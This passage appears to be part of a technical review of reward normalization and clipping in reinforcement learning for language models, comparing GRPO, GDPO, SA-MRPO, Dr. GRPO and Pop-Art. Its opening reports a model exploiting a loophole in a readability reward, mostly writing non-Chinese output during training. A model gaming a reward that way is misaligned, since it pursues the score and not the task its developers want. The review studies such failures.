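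GRPO maximized the declared sum better than MO-GRPO did, with two average scores that add up to 1.50, compared with 1.35. But the readability score had a loophole, and the scale of the rewards made it worth exploiting.

A second experiment, on translation into Chinese with a different readability score, separates the effect of the loophole from the effect of reward scale. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO training. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate against the untrained model from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate rose only from 71.7% to 74.0%. Repairing the reward removed most of the difference between the two methods, so separate normalization is most useful when a reward has a flaw that nobody has noticed.

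The researchers also tried standardizing each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured beforehand on older translation data. This also prevented the failure, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that giving the rewards a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing that scale for each group. However, fixed statistics require a separate pass over the data and may not suit text from another domain.

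The win rates call for some caution because a language model judged the comparisons and the study had no human evaluation. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MO-GRPO won 88.8% of comparisons with the untrained model, although BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The judge evidently responded to something neither reward measured.

The simulated test of MO-GRPO, a choice among 50 options with three rewards, is weaker evidence about the relative importance of rewards. MO-GRPO learned faster than GRPO, but the options had nearly the same ranking on every reward, and the rewards differed mainly in how much random noise the researchers had added. The reward whose values varied most was therefore also the noisiest, so reducing its influence reduced the noise.

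Giving rewards equal influence can also stall training when they conflict. In a test on following general instructions, one reward model tended to favor longer answers, while a second reward favored answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56, but the length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.28 and 0.42, almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter and conflict. But a developer might accept a slightly worse length for a better answer, and equal standardized weights rule out that trade without anyone having considered it.

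### Different rewards with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues also object that sum-then-normalize can give the same advantages to different reward totals. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. Their totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. In all three cases GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, because standardizing two different numbers always produces the same pair. An answer that satisfied both objectives therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that satisfied a single objective. Under normalize-then-sum, totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41, while 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71.

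With more answers or more rewards, the number of distinct advantages grows much faster under GDPO than under GRPO, which the researchers take as a sign of a richer training signal. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an image captioning project at Apple, extends the argument to continuous rewards. If the other answers in the group stay fixed, an answer's advantage under sum-then-normalize depends only on its total reward. An accurate but incomplete caption therefore gets the same advantage as a complete but less accurate one if their scores have the same total.

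A weighted sum is supposed to treat equal totals equally. A developer who gives accuracy and completeness the same weight is saying that a point of one makes up for a point of the other. Normalizing each reward separately before summing also produces ties, but between different answers. Take four answers with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). GRPO, which normalizes the summed reward, gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.58. Separate normalization gives the first 0.73 and the next two 0.42, because fewer answers in the group earned the first reward. The extra distinction reflects how rare each success was in this group, which may or may not match how important it is.

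In one of the GDPO paper's examples, GDPO with equal reward weights gives every answer an advantage of zero, just as GRPO does, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would be nonzero. The example has three answers, of which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The totals are all 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO standardizes each reward separately, but the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so each answer's two standardized values are opposites and sum to zero.

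Separate normalization can also discard information that the sum keeps. With only two answers, standardizing a reward preserves which answer scored higher but not by how much. In the two-answer example, A scored 8 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and B scored 4 and 1. Normalizing each reward separately within the pair gives each answer +0.71 on one reward and −0.71 on the other. Both advantages are therefore zero and the pair provides no training signal, although the raw sum favored A and dividing by the training data's standard deviations favored B.

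### Tool calling with and without the division

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using the format reward of 0 or 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four answers per prompt. They repeated each run five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use.

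| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO scored higher on both objectives at both sizes, though for the larger model the difference in format was only 0.6 points. In the variant that scored zero on format, the researchers subtracted the group's mean from the total reward but no longer divided by the standard deviation. The correctness reward rose about as high in training as with GDPO, but the model did not learn the required format in any of the five runs.

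Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The division applies to the total reward, so it cannot have changed the relative weights of the individual rewards within a group. A likelier explanation is that it enlarges the updates from prompts where the answers differ only in format. Without the division, these updates would be small compared with those from prompts where correctness varies.

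This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order of operations, because GDPO also standardizes over the batch, and some of its runs failed to converge without that step. Separate normalization also raised the relative weight of format whenever correctness varied more than format within a group. A GRPO run with a larger fixed weight on format might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers did not report one.

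GDPO's advantage was less consistent in the other experiments. On math problems with a 4,000-token limit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of AIME competition problems after GDPO training and 23.1% after GRPO, and it exceeded the limit less often after GDPO. Before either training, the model solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. For a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of five benchmarks. In a coding experiment with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong answers.

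Ye and colleagues also report better captions with separate normalization than with plain GRPO. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used separate normalization to train models that write several tokens at once to be both accurate and fast. When they added the raw rewards together, the accuracy reward, which was either −1 or 1, often outweighed small differences in speed. Normalizing the rewards separately greatly reduced the share of answer pairs with nearly identical advantages.

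If every answer in a group is wrong, accuracy does not vary, so speed alone determines the advantages and training reinforces the fastest wrong answer. Hu and colleagues therefore discarded every prompt for which the model had written no correct answers, and added a separate loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers.

### The price of an unsafe answer in a group of eight

Separate normalization assumes that one standard deviation of each reward, measured within the group at hand, is worth the same. For a yes-or-no reward, that standard deviation depends only on how many answers passed. If a share p of the group is safe, it is √(p(1 − p)), and the standardized gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is

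gap = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

The table applies this to groups of eight answers. The last column assumes that helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2 points within the group.

| Unsafe answers | Standardized gap | Extra helpfulness points that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none needed |
| 1 | 3.02 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0 | none needed |

Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing the variance, which lowers 3.02 to 2.83 and 2.00 to 1.87. If none or all of the answers are unsafe, the standard deviation is zero. Implementations then set the standardized reward to zero or add a tiny constant to the divisor, which also gives zero.

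The declared weight and the harm done by an unsafe answer are the same in every row, but the extra helpfulness an unsafe answer needs to break even depends on which answers the model sampled. It needs six extra points on one prompt and four on the next, where half the answers are unsafe.

Penalizing rare failures heavily might suit safety. A model that gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time will produce at least one in only about 8% of its groups of eight, so each of the few chances to correct it should have a large effect. But the formula applies to every yes-or-no reward. The gap between passing and failing answers is 3.02 whether the one failing answer in a group of eight lacks a closing tag or recommends a dangerous dose.

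The amount of helpfulness needed to offset an unsafe answer also depends on how much the helpfulness scores vary within the group. Suppose seven safe answers all score 8.00 for helpfulness, and the eighth is unsafe and scores 8.01. The unsafe answer is the only one that differs on either reward, so it gets −2.65 for safety and +2.65 for helpfulness, and its advantage is zero. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise in the reward model, fully offsets the safety violation. Real groups are rarely this uniform, but the closer their answers are in helpfulness, the less extra helpfulness it takes to offset an unsafe one.

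In the raw sum, a safety point is always worth the same number of helpfulness points, regardless of the other responses in the group, but the rewards' arbitrary scales make it difficult to choose that number sensibly. Normalizing each reward before summing removes the dependence on scale, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the advantages. For the same reason, it erases any priority that a developer expressed through a reward's range. The developer has to express priorities as weights on the standardized rewards instead, and no fixed weight can keep the penalty for an unsafe answer equal to six helpfulness points in every group.

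### Objectives that are almost satisfied

Some objectives are much easier to learn than others. In the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness dropped at first while it learned to be brief. An easy objective keeps its influence even after the model has nearly mastered it, because when one answer in a group fails, separate normalization still puts a gap of 3.02 between that answer and the rest.

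*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes SA-MRPO, a method that gives an objective less weight as its average reward approaches the maximum. The method measures each objective's saturation s as the position of its average reward in the current batch between the lowest possible value (s = 0) and the highest (s = 1). It then multiplies the objective's declared weight by (1 − s)^γ, where a larger γ makes the discount stronger. When γ is 0, SA-MRPO is the same as GDPO.

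Suppose format has reached 95% of its maximum and correctness 40%. With γ at 1, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.60, which increases the weight of correctness relative to format by a factor of 12. With γ at 0.25, the factor is 1.9. The discount can change whether training makes an answer more or less likely. If an answer has a standardized score of +1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness, GDPO with equal weights makes it more likely, but SA-MRPO makes it less likely once γ exceeds ln 3 / ln 12, or about 0.44.

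Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give correct, short answers and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The results after training are averages over two or three runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO (γ = 0.75) | 49.9% | 856 |

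SA-MRPO was far more accurate than GRPO with answers of similar length, and this comparison is some of the clearest evidence against the plain sum. Its lead over GDPO is harder to interpret because its answers were 76% longer than GDPO's. SAW, another 2026 method, adjusts weights according to how much each reward varies. It was 2.5 points less accurate than SA-MRPO, but runs of the same method differed by about two points, so there were too few runs to tell which method is better.

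In separate experiments with one training run per configuration, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often in 10. In code generation, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, but a larger share of its programs had errors on three. SA-MRPO shifts training effort from the easier objective to the harder one, which usually makes performance on the easier one somewhat worse.

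That exchange may be fine for formatting but dangerous for safety. Suppose 99% of a model's answers are safe and its helpfulness is halfway up its scale. With γ at 1, the multipliers are 0.01 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. In a group with one unsafe answer, an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations in helpfulness would offset the violation, compared with 3.02 under GDPO. The rule gives the last 1% little weight because it is small, although for some objectives eliminating those last failures is the reason for training.

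Wang and colleagues did not test a safety objective. They acknowledge that the method does not protect what the model has already learned, and that the model may be unable to reach a reward's maximum. An objective stuck at 60% because its scoring program is faulty would keep its high weight indefinitely.

### The setting that chooses the order

In TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, users choose between the two orders with the `multi_objective_aggregation` setting. The default is `sum_then_normalize`, according to the *GRPO Trainer* documentation. The alternative, `normalize_then_sum`, is the GDPO version, including the final standardization over the batch. According to the *Paper Index* in a later version of the documentation, which lists 1.10.0 as the stable release, users who want GDPO still have to select `normalize_then_sum` themselves.

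Every reward has a weight of 1 unless the developer sets `reward_weights`. By default, the model writes eight answers per prompt, and `scale_rewards` divides by the standard deviation of each group. A developer who supplies two reward functions and keeps the defaults is therefore treating one raw point of each as worth the same.

The same weights multiply raw rewards under the default order and standardized rewards under `normalize_then_sum`. Suppose a developer trains a tool-calling model with weights of 1 and 1, and in a typical group the standard deviation is 0.5 for format and 1.5 for correctness. A format point is worth one correctness point under the default, but three under `normalize_then_sum`. To keep roughly the original ratio after switching, the developer would have to change the weights to 0.5 for format and 1.5 for correctness. TRL logs each reward's standard deviation during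 training, which gives a starting estimate, but the right correction differs from group to group.

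## How normalization decides which questions count most

A model trained only to answer correctly has a single reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so there are no objectives to weigh against each other. But GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each question's group of answers, which is 0.33 if one of eight answers is correct and 0.5 if four are. The division therefore determines how much each question counts relative to the others.

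### From the success rate to the arcsine

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. In a large group, subtracting the mean leaves each answer an advantage of R − p, where R is its reward. Averaged over the model's answers, the resulting update is ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), turns the update into

∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

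If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1−p)). Dividing the gradient of p by this standard deviation gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1−p)). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) concludes that GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, approximately maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over questions, while training without the division maximizes the average success rate.

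A question's weight is the slope of the curve at the model's success rate on that question. The slope is 4.6 at a success rate of 5% and 2 at 50%, so a percentage point of improvement counts about 2.3 times as much on the harder question as on the easier one. The weight is symmetric around 50%, so a question that the model already answers correctly 95% of the time gets the same extra weight as one it answers correctly 5% of the time.

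Davis and Recht derive the objectives behind other training rules in the same way. The table gives the large-group form of each objective and the weights that follow from it.

| Rule | What training maximizes | Weight at 5%, relative to 50% | Weight at 95%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | p | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Divide by the variance | log(p/(1−p)) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
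| Average over correct answers only | log p | 10 | 0.5 |

Only the last rule favors hard questions over easy ones. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these curves to the plain success rate, but they show how to build advantages that follow whatever curve a developer chooses.

The size of an update depends on ∇p as well as the weight, and ∇p shrinks when a question is almost never or almost always solved. In the simplest model, with one adjustable parameter per question, ∇p equals p(1−p). Questions solved 50% of the time then produce the largest updates, with or without division by the standard deviation. A question solved 5% of the time produces an update 19% as large without the division and 44% as large with it.

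### What remains of the weighting in groups of eight

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how much the division matters on Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 maths problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Extreme problems are those with success rates below 10% or above 90%. For large groups, the division raises their share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

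Developers usually sample about eight answers per question, which makes the shift much smaller. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸, or 66% when p is 5%. Across Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. With groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%, partly because the model failed every attempt at 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in every attempt at 7.2%.

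Small groups also understate how unusual a rare success is. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a correct answer deserves an advantage of 0.95/0.218, or 4.4. But a group of eight with one correct answer has an average of 12.5%, and the correct answer gets only 2.6. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that in mixed groups, correct answers to hard questions receive too little credit on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cure this. (If training only subtracts the mean, the error disappears once the unanimous groups are included in the average, so the objective is still the success rate.)

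The exact formula for finite groups includes both effects. With eight answers per question, a percentage point of improvement at a 5% success rate counts about 1.3 times as much as a point at 50%, instead of 2.3 times, and no question can count more than about 1.4 times as much. This fits a simulation by Bay and Yearick, in which 6,000 artificial questions started with success rates drawn from Big-Math. With groups of eight, extreme questions supplied 17.0% of the gradient with the division and 14.3% without it. The arcsine therefore gives the right direction for the effect in ordinary runs but overestimates its size. Larger groups bring back the full weighting, so a developer who raises the group size to reduce noise also changes which questions count most.

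### Why Dr. GRPO drops the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this weighting a question-level difficulty bias. They note that normalizing advantages was already common in reinforcement learning, but usually over a whole batch, which divides every question by the same number. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the group's mean but no longer divides by its standard deviation or by answer length. Removing both divisions gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average reward.

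It is less clear whether this makes models more accurate. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, and the main benefit in their experiments was shorter wrong answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares several variants on a one-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on grade-school maths. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about 1 percentage point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs.

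Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games and two kinds of maths problem. GRPO and Dr. GRPO scored within a point of each other on three of the four tasks. On FrozenLake, a game in which the model crosses a slippery grid and earns a reward only if it reaches the goal, GRPO succeeded 70.9% of the time and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. Step size may explain part of the gap, because both methods used the same learning rate. A right-or-wrong reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so omitting the division by standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, at least halves every update.

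### When the differences are mostly noise

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also amplifies a reward model's noise when answers are nearly tied. Suppose the true scores of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a second prompt, the noise is the same, but the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Noise makes up 4% of the variance in the first group and 94% in the second. Without the division, the second group's advantages are a fifth as large as the first's. The division makes them equally large, so a group of near-ties influences training as much as a group with clear winners.

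*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and tests it by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts. Removing the division from GRPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The paper's own method multiplies the quality score by a measure of how different an answer is from the rest of its group. It changed quality less consistently but raised the average number of distinct answers per prompt from 3.35 to 5.49. In maths, where a program checks the answer and the reward contains almost no noise, the division made little difference.

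Wang and colleagues formalize the noise argument. They prove that when advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, the error in a prompt's update has a lower bound proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. If that standard deviation halves and the noise stays the same, the bound quadruples. For a perfect checker the bound is zero, which agrees with the maths result. But if all eight answers are correct and an imperfect checker rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6.

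Their remedy is to rank prompts by reward variance and train only on those at the top. Added to GRPO, this raised success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it on FrozenLake by 3 points. The filter also weights questions, and it counteracts the division by discarding the low-variance prompts that the division would amplify. It relies on variance indicating that there is something to learn. When the researchers made the outcomes of moves in FrozenLake mostly random, the filter's advantage disappeared because luck then produced most of the variance.

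When scores come from a reward model, removing the division by their spread also weights prompts unequally. Prompts with widely spread scores get larger updates, and that spread depends partly on how consistently annotators agreed.

### A 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer

Training applies an answer's advantage to each of its tokens, the words and word fragments a language model writes. A developer then has to combine the tokens into one update. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers. A common alternative averages over all tokens at once. For a group consisting of one short and one long answer, the weights are:

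| | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer averaging, each token | 1/200 | 1/2,000 |
| Per-answer averaging, whole answer | 50% | 50% |
| Per-token averaging, each token | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 |
| Per-token averaging, whole answer | 9% | 91% |

Under per-answer averaging, a token in the short answer counts ten times as much as one in the long answer. If both answers are correct, training reinforces the short one's tokens more strongly, so the model learns to keep correct answers short. If both are wrong and other answers in the group are right, training discourages the long one's tokens less, so the model's wrong answers grow longer. This happens even though the reward does not depend on length.

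Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by answer length contributed to the growth in answer length that many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. In their runs, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant such as the maximum permitted length, curbed this growth. All five open-source PPO implementations they examined also divide by answer length, though the published PPO objective does not. They suspect that the practice came from pretraining, where every text fills a context of the same length and averaging harmlessly improves numerical stability.

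The size of the effect is disputed. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it is minor in GRPO, because correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to each step, but more serious in GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

Per-answer averaging can also reinforce or discourage an opening that right and wrong answers share. Suppose the short answer is right, the long one is wrong, and both begin with the same sentence. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so with equal token weights their effects on that sentence cancel, as they should, because the sentence doesn't distinguish right from wrong. With weights of 1/200 and 1/2,000, the right answer has the larger effect, and training reinforces the sentence. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, identify such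 distortions on shared openings as a general result of weighting the answers in a group unequally.

Per-token averaging has critics too. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) says it upsets the balance between right and wrong answers when their lengths differ. In the same example, the wrong answer supplies 91% of the total weight. *EviRover* (2026) objects that a few very long answers can dominate an update, especially for agents, whose action records vary greatly in length. The two answers in the example carry about as much independent information as 1.2 equally weighted ones.

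If the goal is the highest average reward, the mathematics favors weighting every token equally. The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and the gradient does not divide that sum by the answer's length. The objection in *EviRover* is therefore about noise, and a developer might accept some bias to reduce it. The choice also depends on what the long answers are for. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which describes a model that chooses between brief and extended reasoning, rejected per-answer averaging because it would have weakened training on the extended mode, which handles the hardest problems.

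### When every weighting leads to the same model

Davis and Recht give a reason not to worry about the difference between the arcsine and the plain success rate. Both increase with p, as do the logarithm and the log odds, so a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly maximizes all of them by putting all its probability on correct answers. Davis and Recht compare the debate over GRPO to the choice between two standard losses for training classifiers, which usually give similar results when data are plentiful.

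The argument requires that success on one question never has to come at the expense of another. A small model with limited capacity may be unable to satisfy all questions, and then the weights decide which ones it gives up. A KL penalty has a similar effect, because a question with more weight can pull the model further from its starting point before the penalty stops it. Training also has to continue until it reaches the optimum. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, every question had its own parameter, so nothing prevented the model from solving all of them. After 150 steps, the quarter of questions that had started out hardest had an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. (Here too, the larger steps that the division produces may account for part of the gap.)

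Normalizing rewards by division can move the optimum if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as with a diversity bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyzes a case in which training settles on a mixture of two answers. For groups of four, the division changed the predicted probability of one answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. More training would not remove the difference between the results with and without the division.

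### Prompts from different languages, domains and users

If difficulty differs between groups of users, weighting prompts by difficulty also weights users. Suppose a model answers 90% of English prompts and 50% of Swahili prompts correctly, with equal numbers of each. An update that raises English by 0.5 points and lowers Swahili by 0.6 reduces the average success rate. But with very large groups of sampled answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives a one-point change in English 1.67 times the weight of the same change in Swahili, so the update still improves the training objective. With groups of eight answers, the factor is 1.25, which is enough to produce the same result. If the rates were 50% for English and 5% for Swahili, Swahili would get the extra weight instead, so the division doesn't consistently help the users who are worse off.

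If the model has a 1% chance of success on each prompt in some language, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them. Reweighting the remaining groups can't help much until the model succeeds more often or developers sample more answers.

The division helps when prompts come from different domains. Suppose a program marks maths answers 0 or 1, with a typical standard deviation of 0.4 within a group, and a reward model scores essays with a standard deviation of 2. Without the division, essay prompts would produce advantages five times as large as maths prompts, only because the reward scales differ. Dividing by a single standard deviation for each domain, measured over many prompts, would fix this without reweighting the questions within that domain.

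Answer length also affects how much weight a prompt gets. If maths answers average 5,000 tokens and chat answers 200, averaging over all tokens in a mixed batch gives a maths prompt 25 times the weight of a chat prompt. Similarly, if a tokenizer needs twice as many tokens for the same answer in one language as in another, prompts in the first language get twice the weight.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives indirect evidence of how the division affects different populations. It includes an experiment on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. On a score where lower is better, GRPO got 0.508 with the division and 0.491 without it in groups of two, which the paper treats as no difference. In groups of four, GRPO did slightly worse with the division (0.207) than without it (0.181). The experiment concerns the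 spread of opinions, so it doesn't show how much accuracy one language gains or loses when another shares its training run.

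## Clipping rewards and gradients

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation scales all differences between them by the same factor, whereas clipping changes only the values beyond a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a reward of 0.5 stays at 0.5, while rewards of 2 and 200 both become 1. Because the scale factor now depends on the size of the reward, no single ratio describes the trade-off between objectives.

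### Ghosts and pellets

Reward clipping became common through research on Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent that learned seven games with the same settings for each. Because the games' scores differ greatly in scale, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the updates, so one learning rate worked for all seven games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. A 2015 version of the agent, DQN, clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and played many more games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports top Atari scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball.

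In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets and can sometimes eat the ghosts too. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) lists a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at 100 to 1,600, so the most valuable ghost is worth 64 pellets. (The gap is even wider in the arcade game, where a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost 200 to 1,600.) Clipping made the rewards for pellets and ghosts equal, so the agent learned to score as often as possible rather than to maximize its total score.

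Many Atari games reward frequent scoring anyway, so the agents still did well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) makes this point and reports a higher mean score with clipping than with the alternatives it tested.

### How Pop-Art replaced the clip

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted agents to learn from unclipped scores. DQN predicts the total future reward for each action, giving less weight to later rewards, and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. When it learned from unclipped scores, its prediction errors and the resulting gradients were very small in some games and very large in others. Across 95% of the games, typical gradient norms spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate suited them all.

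Their method, Pop-Art, standardizes the targets that the network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets. The network outputs a standardized prediction n, and the actual prediction is σn + μ. Each new target Y leads to three steps:

1. Update μ and σ to new values μ′ and σ′.
2. Adjust the network's last layer so that every actual prediction stays the same, which requires n′ = (σn + μ − μ′)/σ′.
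3. Train the network to move n′ towards (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and n is 2, so the network predicts 5 × 2 + 10 = 20 points. If a large target raises μ to 12 and σ to 16, step 2 changes n to 0.5, and the prediction is still 16 × 0.5 + 12 = 20. Without this step, the prediction would jump to 16 × 2 + 12 = 44, although the agent had learned nothing new about that situation.

Pop-Art narrowed the range of typical gradient norms to less than two orders of magnitude. Within a game, it divides all rewards by the same number, so the most valuable ghost is still worth 64 times as much as a pellet. The Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

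Removing the clip didn't help in every game. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent shot at anything that moved, while the Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level. The Pop-Art agent scored less in the long run, which van Hasselt and colleagues attribute partly to the agents' short horizon of about a dozen seconds. Across 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32, and the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points, though individual games showed large gains and losses.

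### One agent for 57 games

In those experiments, a separate agent learned each game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 games, which made the games competing objectives. Clipping alone could not balance them, because a game that gives 1 point at every step produces far larger totals than one that gives 1 point a minute, and the totals also grow as the agent improves. Hessel and colleagues therefore gave each game its own μ and σ and divided that game's updates by its σ.

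The table shows the agent's median score over the 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Hessel and colleagues wanted every game to have a similar impact on learning. That suits a benchmark that reports the median score across games, but it assumes that all the games matter equally and that a standard deviation of total reward has equal value in each. As with moving reward statistics in RLHF, the relative weight of a point in each game also drifts during training, because a point counts for less once the agent's total rewards in that game vary more.

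Pop-Art doesn't always remove the effect of reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on Catch, a simple game, with 12 runs per setting. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, the agent scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, both versions performed about as well as random play.

Atari researchers still clip rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports results in the game's original points, so readers can see how well an agent trained on clipped rewards scores in the actual game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says clipping is often acceptable but is not the same as optimizing the game's score. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) objects that clipping hides part of the reward from the agent, since rewards of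 1 point and 1,000 points both become 1.

### Rare, severe penalties in language-model training

Developers of language models often standardize a reward first and clip the result. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* gives the formula as

r̃ = clip((r − mean) / std, −δ, δ)

where δ is the largest standardized reward allowed in either direction. In its experiments, a larger δ let the model change more and reach higher rewards late in training, but higher rewards did not reliably mean better answers in human evaluation. It recommends a loose limit, combined with other constraints such as a KL penalty. There is a good reason to have some limit, because an extreme score may be a mistake by the reward model.

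An extreme score may also be correct. Suppose a medical chatbot's safety reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary answers, but one answer in a thousand recommends a dangerous dose and scores −20. The standard deviation over all answers is 1.18, so the dangerous answer standardizes to −16.9. Clipping at δ = 5, a limit that Alibaba's medical chatbot used alongside its frozen reward statistics, raises this to −5. A much milder failure with a raw score of −6 also becomes −5. If the developer adds a standardized helpfulness reward with equal weight, five standard deviations of extra helpfulness are enough to make up for the dangerous dose. Without clipping, it would take about 17.

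The developer can't fix this by making the penalty harsher. With a penalty of −200, the dangerous answer still ends up at −5, and the standard deviation rises to 6.4. This shrinks the safety differences between ordinary answers to less than a fifth of their previous size.

For a yes-or-no reward, a failure standardizes to −√((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of answers that fail. Without a limit, the penalty grows as failures become rarer. Setting the limit δ to 5 caps the penalty once fewer than about 4% of answers fail. The limit affects rewards standardized over large batches or fixed reference samples, but not those in a GRPO group of eight, where no standardized reward can exceed √7 (about 2.65) in magnitude.

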